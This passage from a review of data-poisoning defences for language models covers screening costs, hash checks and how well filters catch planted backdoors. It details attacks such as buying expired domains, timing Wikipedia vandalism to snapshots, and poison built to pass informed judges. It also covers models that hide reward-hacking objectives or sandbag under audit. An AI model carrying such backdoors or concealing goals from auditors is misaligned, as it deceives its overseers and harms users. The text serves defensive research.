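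Screening takes little compute compared with training, but more than some scans of a finished model. BAIT scans an 8B model in 17 minutes on one GPU, while the small classifier would need 87 days to read that model's training data. More demanding detectors take more compute than screening does. Trying every pair of tokens as a trigger takes about 180 times as much as the small classifier, and training a hundred shadow models takes 24,000 times as much. The case for screening therefore also depends on what it can detect. BAIT looks only for fixed outputs, while a screener could in principle recognise any behaviour that the poisoned text describes or demonstrates.

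A developer can save compute by letting a small classifier read everything and sending only a suspicious share s of the text to a larger judge. If the two have n₁ and n₂ parameters, the overhead is

(n₁ + s·n₂) / (3N)

Screening with a 100M classifier and an 8B judge that reads 1% of the text takes 0.75% of the compute needed to train an 8B model. However, the judge never sees what the classifier lets through. If the classifier catches 98% of the poison and the judge confirms 95% of that, the pair catches 93%.

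Screening for poison after quality filtering also reduces the compute needed, because ordinary quality filters discard most of the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the quality classifier behind DCLM, a public web dataset, kept only 11.2% of English pages from a raw crawl. Screening all of those pages for poison would take about nine times as much compute as screening only the ones the classifier kept.

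### Overheads in practice

Two projects from 2025 show roughly what screening costs. Both removed dangerous knowledge from pretraining data, but neither looked for planted poison, so they provide little evidence of how much poison screening would catch.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The full pipeline searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and sent the 8% to 9% that contained at least two of them to ModernBERT-Large, a classifier with about 400 million parameters. This added 0.83% to the compute used for training. A lighter version, which used only the term list on the main pretraining data, added 0.61%.

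These figures fit the formula reasonably well. If the classifier had read all 550 billion tokens, it would have added about 1.4% to the training compute. The term list reduced that to about 0.25%. About 70% of the total overhead came from preparation, mostly running a 70B model to label and write examples for training the classifier. Preparation doesn't have to grow with the dataset, so on 15 trillion tokens it would be a negligible share of the training compute.

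The 0.83% figure is a little low. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs used 8.32ND FLOP because they saved memory by repeating some calculations. Measured against the usual 6ND, the overhead is about 1.2%. FLOP counts also leave out the time processors spend waiting. Filtering occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours used to train one model. The term search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs probably sat idle for much of that time, which likely explains the higher percentage. A better-organised pipeline could avoid this. The developer also has to screen a dataset only once, however many models it trains on that data.

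*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least compute searched for a list of names. The one that used the most gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large chat model, a description of the forbidden content and had it judge each document. On test documents written by a language model, this method had the best F1 score, 0.96. (F1 combines the share of bad documents a filter catches with the share of documents it flags that are bad, and 1 is perfect.) But running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, that scored 0.94.

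Chen and colleagues also tried the small model followed by the large judge. On real pretraining data, the combination worked worse than the small model alone and did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which the judge had done well. Anyone who tests a poison screener on poison they wrote themselves could run into the same problem.

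### Checking where the data came from

Some checks don't involve reading the text. They guard against attackers who change a known source. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to make such a change.

The first way exploits datasets that are published as lists of web addresses. Users download the content, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put new content at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack changed the model's answer for the targeted picture 60% of the time. They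 found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

A cryptographic hash prevents this attack. It is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. The maintainer publishes the hash H(x) of each item x, and the downloader discards any received file x′ unless H(x′) = H(x). Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now have published hashes.

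Screening discards usable data. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A check that requires an exact match would therefore discard 62% of the images still available, even though websites often make harmless changes, such as resizing an image. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that passes it.

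The second way exploits the full snapshots of Wikipedia that developers download. Wikipedia makes these twice a month by copying its articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict when the process will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise the article just beforehand. Even if editors soon undo the damage, the snapshot keeps the bad version permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, ignoring the limits and bans that would stop anyone from making so many edits. For some other languages, the figure was as high as 25%.

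Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so a malicious edit would usually be gone before its article was copied, and about 90% of articles would be safe (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and add the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch, and neither works if the edit looks correct to a human reader.

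These checks are much less useful for ordinary web pages. A matching hash shows that a page hasn't changed since somebody collected it. If an attacker wrote the poisoned page before then, the hash will match and the page will pass the check. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages used in many pretraining datasets, has no trusted original version to compare with and no editors to reverse changes. They suggest accepting content only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them, but they leave the details to future work.

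Official guidance emphasises these source checks. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning, recommends that data providers publish hashes and that downloaders verify them. According to the guide, filtering can remove some poison, but finding it in a very large dataset may be difficult. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to record where their data came from, verify hashes and use digital signatures. These measures help protect a dataset after collection, but an attacker can plant poisoned web pages before collection, so a developer also has to examine the text.

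### Checking the text itself

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it would stop an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. But an attacker can easily evade this by varying the text. Exact matching would remove few of the documents that Souly and colleagues or Hu and colleagues planted.

Rule-based filters remove pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or too few common words. A perplexity filter runs a small language model over the text and removes text that the model predicts poorly. This should catch long stretches of random tokens, but it does badly when the poison is fluent. For example, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter for fine-tuning data, set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others.

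In those last two datasets, the poisoned examples were much easier to predict than the clean ones. The filter's ROC-AUC was 0.08 and 0.10, so it usually ranked clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Flagging unusually predictable text instead would have given 0.92 and 0.90, but a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like wouldn't know whether to remove the most predictable examples or the least predictable ones.

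Outlier detection is meant to find examples that differ from the rest in some general way. One version trains a model for a while and removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that models learn poison more slowly than ordinary tasks. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), which studied fine-tuning data that taught a model to refuse certain requests, discarding the half of the examples with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have. The researchers think the poisoned examples were easy for the model because it already knew how to refuse.

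*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several outlier detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which at its cut-off means it caught roughly four in ten of the poisoned examples. The judge rated each example's quality, and well-written poison can pass that test. A judge might do better if asked whether a document seems to teach a strange rule.

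A classifier must be trained on examples of what it should find. O'Brien and colleagues built up a set of almost 200,000 labelled documents from a published collection of relevant research papers. There is no comparable collection of real poison. A developer could write its own examples, covering the kinds of attack that researchers have published, but the resulting classifier might recognise only those kinds. In one of their methods, Chen and colleagues trained a model on harmful text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. A developer could do the same with a model trained on known poison.

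All of these methods judge each document separately, so they miss repetition across documents. Software documentation is full of odd instructions, so a single note saying that a certain file path requires a certain download is only weak evidence of poisoning. It is much more suspicious when thousands of documents on unrelated subjects give the same instruction, as Hu and colleagues' documents do. Counting how often each web address appears in a download command, and on how many different sites, would take little compute. No one seems to have tested this on pretraining poison.

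### How accurate does a screener have to be?

A dataset of 260 billion tokens, the size of the largest in Souly and colleagues' experiments, might contain 260 million documents. A screener that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would then discard about 260,000 of them. The developer can accept this loss because nobody has to review the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter discarded 8.4% of their pretraining documents, about 35 million, and average scores on general-knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point.

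A developer could therefore tolerate a false alarm rate far above 0.1% if that meant catching more poison. The losses may be uneven, though. For example, a filter for odd strings would probably remove more computer code and text in rare languages than news articles.

Missed poison is more serious. If an attacker plants k poisoned documents and the screener misses a share μ of them, μk get through. An attacker who needs m poisoned documents in the final dataset must plant m/μ.

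| Share of poison missed | What remains of 250 planted documents | Number to plant for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 10% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | probably none | 250,000 |

A filter that misses 1% of the poison is very safe against an attacker who plants 250 documents, but it gives no protection against one who plants 25,000, because about 250 would get through. Since 100 documents were too few to create the gibberish backdoor, catching 60% of the 250 would have stopped it. Hu and colleagues argue that filters must catch nearly all of the poison because so little of it is enough, which is too strict a requirement when the attacker plants only 250 documents.

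Attacks that need more poison are also sensitive to losing some of it. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for their punctuation trigger from 0.1% of the data to 0.01%, the attack success rate of their 4B agent fell from 20% to 0.8%. A screener that caught 90% of the poison would have had about the same effect. Each result comes from a single training run, and they did not repeat the test with their more effective file-path trigger. A screener needs near-perfect recall only if the attacker can plant many times more documents than the backdoor needs.

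The table treats each document as a separate chance to catch the attacker, but documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a screener is likely to catch most of them or miss most of them. A screener with an average miss rate of 1% might catch all the gibberish and let through every fake software note. A separate miss rate for each kind of poison is therefore more useful than the average.

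Screening also gives little sign that an attack has happened. With 250 planted documents, a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the developer would discard about 260,250 documents, and only about one in a thousand would be poison. Finding out whether anyone had tried to poison the model would mean sorting through the discarded documents.

### Tests on planted pretraining poison

Few published tests measure how well screening catches poison in pretraining data. Those tests used ordinary quality filters, and none tried a detector built to find poison.

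The most complete is by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages from Common Crawl and replaced the existing comments with poison, short questions and answers that favoured one company over another. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset, and multiplied the probabilities of three steps:

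P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Rules about length, symbols and repetition removed the most pages, followed by language checks and a quality classifier. Deduplication made no difference.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, and 92.8% when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. The filters evaluate whole pages and discard most pages with comments, so they would have removed nearly all of those poisoned pages anyway. An attacker can compensate by posting more. At these rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. However, the comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them might not be enough to install a backdoor.

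Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, which some developers use to improve web text. They had a language model paraphrase each paragraph, then measured how often the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had designed survived. Gibberish answers survived in 1.2% of documents, answers that repeated the prompt in 1.0%, the trigger for the attack on refusals in 6.7%, and false claims in ordinary English in 65.3%.

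Rewriting is therefore very effective against strange strings, and it doesn't require identifying which documents are poisoned. But it takes about twice as much compute as reading with the same model, because the model has to write the text out as well as read it. With an 8B rewriter, that would add about 67% to the compute needed to train an 8B model.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested text from Poison Fountain, a campaign that supplies corrupted text for websites to feed to AI companies' crawlers. The DCLM quality classifier kept 42.6% of this text, nearly four times the share it kept of ordinary web pages, because it measures how well written a page seems and the corrupted text is well written. The study also ran three published sets of poison, and a clean version of each, through standard filters. The shares of poisoned and clean data that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage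 points, and in some tests more of the poison survived. Those sets were made for a review classifier, a code-completion tool and a safety-trained chat model, so they are only a partial guide to pretraining poison. Only a perplexity filter removed more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones, and the published pipelines don't include one.

The most favourable result is in *Winter Soldier* (2025), where an off-the-shelf quality classifier from Nvidia rated every poisoned document as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to disguise the poison, though, and they don't report how much clean text the classifier would have rejected. That figure matters because a classifier could catch all the poison while also marking half the web as low quality.

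In 2024, Zhang and colleagues predicted that perplexity filters might catch their gibberish attack and that false beliefs would pass most filters, and they called for tests. The rewriting experiment is consistent with these predictions, but nobody appears to have published a test of any filter on the 250 gibberish documents. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that developers include harmless backdoors in large training runs, to learn when attacks work and to provide test cases for detectors. A developer could test its screening in the same way, by adding a few thousand harmless poisoned documents of different kinds to the raw data and counting how many of each kind remain after screening.

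## What does data screening miss, and who cannot do it?

Screening works only if somebody has the data and can recognise the poison in it. The case for it depends largely on a poisoned document showing both the trigger and the target behaviour in readable text. But researchers have taught models things that no document in the training data states or demonstrates. Some attackers don't need to plant documents, and most people who want to test a model never see its training data.

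### Teaching a behaviour that is not in the text

In *Winter Soldier*, researchers taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although that exchange appeared nowhere in the training text. They wanted a dataset's owner to be able to prove that someone had trained on it. They pretrained models of 135M, 360M and 1.4B parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. The secret prompt was 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten random tokens.

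The test checked whether the response's tokens were among the model's 20 most likely choices. For the 1.4B model, the probability of a result this good without the poison was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison therefore had an effect, though a token can rank in the top 20 without the model generating it. Larger models were more sensitive to the poison, and poison made with a model of one size also worked on the other sizes.

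The attacker has to know the target model's tokenizer (the rules that split text into tokens) and architecture, and has to train a similar model first. The researchers did not test whether the effect survives later training. A reader can't tell from the poison what behaviour it teaches, but it reads like word salad, which probably explains why the quality classifier mentioned earlier caught all of it. The researchers also suggest a perplexity filter, but they give only the poison's perplexity, 8.6, and no figure for clean text.

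By contrast, the company-praising comments that Graf and colleagues tried to get past web filters show the behaviour openly, but each one looks like somebody's opinion. To test whether such comments affect a model, they pretrained models of 65M to 1.3B parameters on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The models shifted towards the favoured company, and at the higher doses the shift was about the same at every size. Clean fine-tuning then removed more of this shift from the larger models. The 65M model kept about 40% of it, while the 709M model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse trend for their command-line backdoor, which worked better in larger models.

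### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, came to prefer owls after fine-tuning on those numbers, though a person reading them would find no mention of owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

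A backdoor can pass from one model to another the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then fine-tuned a student, Qwen3.5-9B, on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for names the teacher had not seen in training.

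In that experiment, however, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry far more information than the text. Someone who posts text on the web can't supply those probabilities. A version that used only text needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, and a different kind of teacher.

The need for a shared base model is a bigger obstacle to poisoning pretraining data. The attacker would have to generate the poison with a close relative of a model that doesn't exist yet. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how close the two models must be by fine-tuning small open models that differed in known ways. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same 160M model, 97% did, and the animal's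 probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points among them. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. So a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but the effect nearly disappears without it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models at 7B parameters.

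A developer may not need to recognise this kind of poison to remove it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal in the original experiments. Counting how often each number appears across a dataset might also reveal a signal that reading each list would not. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three 160M models, but only 5% to 36% in four 1B models. They did not try counting as a filter.

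Another possibility is to look for the trait after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, without the training data. Like the other weight comparisons, this needs a clean base model. It could be useful where there is no text to screen, as in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In that study, the student trained only on its own answers, each with a single score from a judge model, and still picked up the judge's hidden trait.

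### Poison that survives an informed filter

The strongest evidence against screening comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers, using the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set. They instructed the teacher model to answer briefly and to feel warmly about a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a judge model found even slightly favourable to it. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, and a typical entry converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

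Models fine-tuned on these answers still took on the preference, and the teacher and student models no longer had to be related. Data written by Gemma-3-12B transferred the preference to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and OLMo-2-13B, and to varying degrees to Llama, Qwen and newer Gemma models of 8B to 14B parameters.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including a baseline that removes a random tenth of the data. The others included word counts, four kinds of outlier detection, a classifier trained on the actual poison, and a judge that knew the target and how the attack worked. Neither the word counts nor any judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The same kinds of filter did catch every example of an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger word.

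The table shows how often each model named the target when asked for its favourite in 50 differently worded questions.

| Target | GPT-4.1: random removal | Informed judge | Rewriting | GPT-4.1 mini: random removal | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
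| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from rewriting marginal. That is fair for the judge but less so for rewriting, which cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases. Rewriting still fell far short of solving the problem, and it did much worse here than on the gibberish that Graf and colleagues had rewritten. The classifier trained on the actual poison reduced the Stalin figure in GPT-4.1 mini to zero but failed on the other three targets.

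An attacker can also give the attack a trigger. In a dataset that was half poison and half clean, the prompts had a faint pro-Reagan slant and the answers a faint pro-Catholic one. Models trained on it mentioned Catholicism more often when a question about religion also mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting stopped this.

Testing the finished model helped when its pro-Reagan preference had no trigger. When an auditor asked directly about preferences, a judge found something odd in every test of this model, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on the version with a trigger.

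### Does this work on pretraining data?

The experiments differ in the training stage they cover and in how much of the data the attacker controls.

| Work | Stage | Model size | Poisoned share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winter Soldier* | Pretraining | 135M to 1.4B | Less than 0.005% |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 65M to 1.3B | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 160M to 1B | All of it |
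| Dubiński and colleagues, French backdoor | Fine-tuning | 9B | All of it |
| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 4B to 27B, plus GPT-4.1 models of undisclosed size | All of it in the main tests |

None of these experiments combines a small poisoned share, a harmful triggered behaviour and text that passes an informed filter. Phantom Transfer's success depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned, while the gibberish backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. In one test of Phantom Transfer, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. To reach the same 40% share of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set, an attacker would need to supply 6 trillion tokens. A smaller share might have some effect, but a few hundred web pages would almost certainly have none.

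The realistic target is a developer who fine-tunes on a dataset that someone else's model wrote. Reading the dataset more carefully would not help much, so the developer has to decide whether to trust its source. For pretraining data, the more pressing worry is the plain-prose poison of Hu and colleagues, which needs to make up only 0.1% of the tokens. They argue that ordinary prose leaves little for a filter to catch. A judge who knew what to look for could still read the rule in that prose, but not in the Phantom Transfer examples.

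### Attackers who bypass the data

Even a perfect filter cannot stop someone from tampering with the model in other ways. An employee could train the model on a few extra files after the official run, or edit its weights directly. A supplier could do the same before handing the model over. Some of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier also leave the training data untouched.

An insider can also remove the evidence. In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues argue that a tester should never count on having the training data, because data is easy to check for backdoors and a sensible attacker would delete the poisoned examples after training. Their paper, *ToxScreen*, gives the example of an employee at a leading AI company who audits a model for behaviour that undermines the company's safety controls. If a colleague planted that behaviour, the auditor may receive different files from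 those used to train the model.

This argument is good for insiders but weaker for the web. Somebody who posts poisoned pages can take them down but can't alter the developer's stored copy. As long as the developer keeps that copy, anyone with access can search it for the poison later, perhaps with a better filter than existed at the time of training.

### Testers who never see the data

People who download an open-weight model usually get the weights and little else. A company that fine-tunes such a model can screen its own examples but not the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Outside auditors often lack access to the pretraining data too, as do governments that want to know whether a foreign model is safe to use. For those governments, the developer might also be the attacker.

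*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows how much difference the data can make. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behavior, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition.

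They then tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge. An auditor who didn't know which politician was involved found nothing, even when told what kind of user triggered the behaviour. An auditor who knew the politician's name got a revealing answer at most 17% of the time. An auditor could try every plausible politician and condition in turn, but Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive for even a moderately long list.

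Reading the training data was much more productive. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated most worrying were poison. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. These numbers are tiny, but one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

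Checking a random sample would not work on pretraining data. If 250 documents out of 260 million are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 100 includes even one is about 0.01%. The data is more useful for following up a lead. Suppose a scan of the model returns a strange phrase, and the tester can't tell whether it is a planted trigger or a jailbreak. A tester who has the training data can search for every document that contains the phrase and see what they would train the model to do, but one who has only the weights has to guess.

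Auditing contests show more realistically how much access helps, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues, teams with different levels of access examined a model that had a hidden objective and had been trained to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Lamerton and Roger add that methods for interpreting the model's internal states could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

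Four teams are too few to separate the value of data from that of weights, time or skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges this limit in a similar contest about models that hide their abilities, which had ten models and one team of auditors. The paper presents its result as a way to learn how methods fail and reports no measured detection rate. In that contest, black-box access was not enough to identify the deceptive models.

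Someone who can't get the training data or a reliable scan can still limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, since no one can guarantee clean data. Their backdoored agent has to run a command to cause harm, whatever the trigger is, so the operator can run it in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These limits work less well when the text itself is harmful, such as biased advice or a program with a subtle flaw.

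### Letting outsiders check the data

A developer could instead give outsiders a reason to trust its account of the data, most simply by publishing a record of what went into training. Some research projects already do this, including Pythia, whose developers released the exact order of the training data. A company that wants to keep its data private could publish only a hash of it before training, which would expose any later change.

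A Merkle tree makes such a record easier to check. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove that a document was in the set, the developer reveals it and one hash from each level of the tree, which is about 28 hashes for 260 million documents. Building the tree takes little compute. A single processor that hashes one gigabyte per second could hash 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token, in about 17 hours.

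The developer could also keep a signed log of the documents each stage of training used and the weights it produced. The signature would reveal later changes to the log, but not whether the log was true when the developer signed it. A dishonest developer could leave the poisoned documents out of the log.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to close this gap with what they call a proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then tests whether that data could have produced those weights.

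The main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, let

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then fade. If the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped part of the listed data, the jump is missing or weaker. The verifier needs to check only about 1% of the data. To stop the developer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards, the scheme derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so changing one document would change both.

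These tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for training. For the 8B model in the earlier example, that is about nine months on one GPU, roughly three times as long as screening the data with the small classifier. If a checkpoint looks suspicious, the verifier repeats the training since the previous checkpoint and compares the weights. Choi and colleagues saved 18 checkpoints in their main experiment, so each repeat would take another 5.6% of the training compute.

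The tests caught every published way of faking such a record. But the memory test can check only documents on the developer's list, so it can't detect data that the developer left off. Repeating part of the training can detect such data, and it revealed an extra 5% of computer code in a single stretch, about 25 million tokens. The 250 gibberish documents contain about a sixtieth as many tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect planted backdoors, small additions of data or small edits to the weights.

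At present, the method is most useful against large lies by a developer, such as hiding a whole category of training data. It would also help when the developer is honest and the poison came from the web, because the verifier would receive the poisoned pages along with the rest of the training data. The verifier would still have to find those pages, but it would have the same filters as the developer and would miss the same poison.

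The method also faces practical obstacles. The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, and the largest model tested had about a billion. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run, and the developer has to hand over its most valuable secrets. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. In principle, cryptographic methods could prove without such tests that a given dataset and training program produced a given set of weights, but Choi and colleagues judged them impractically slow.
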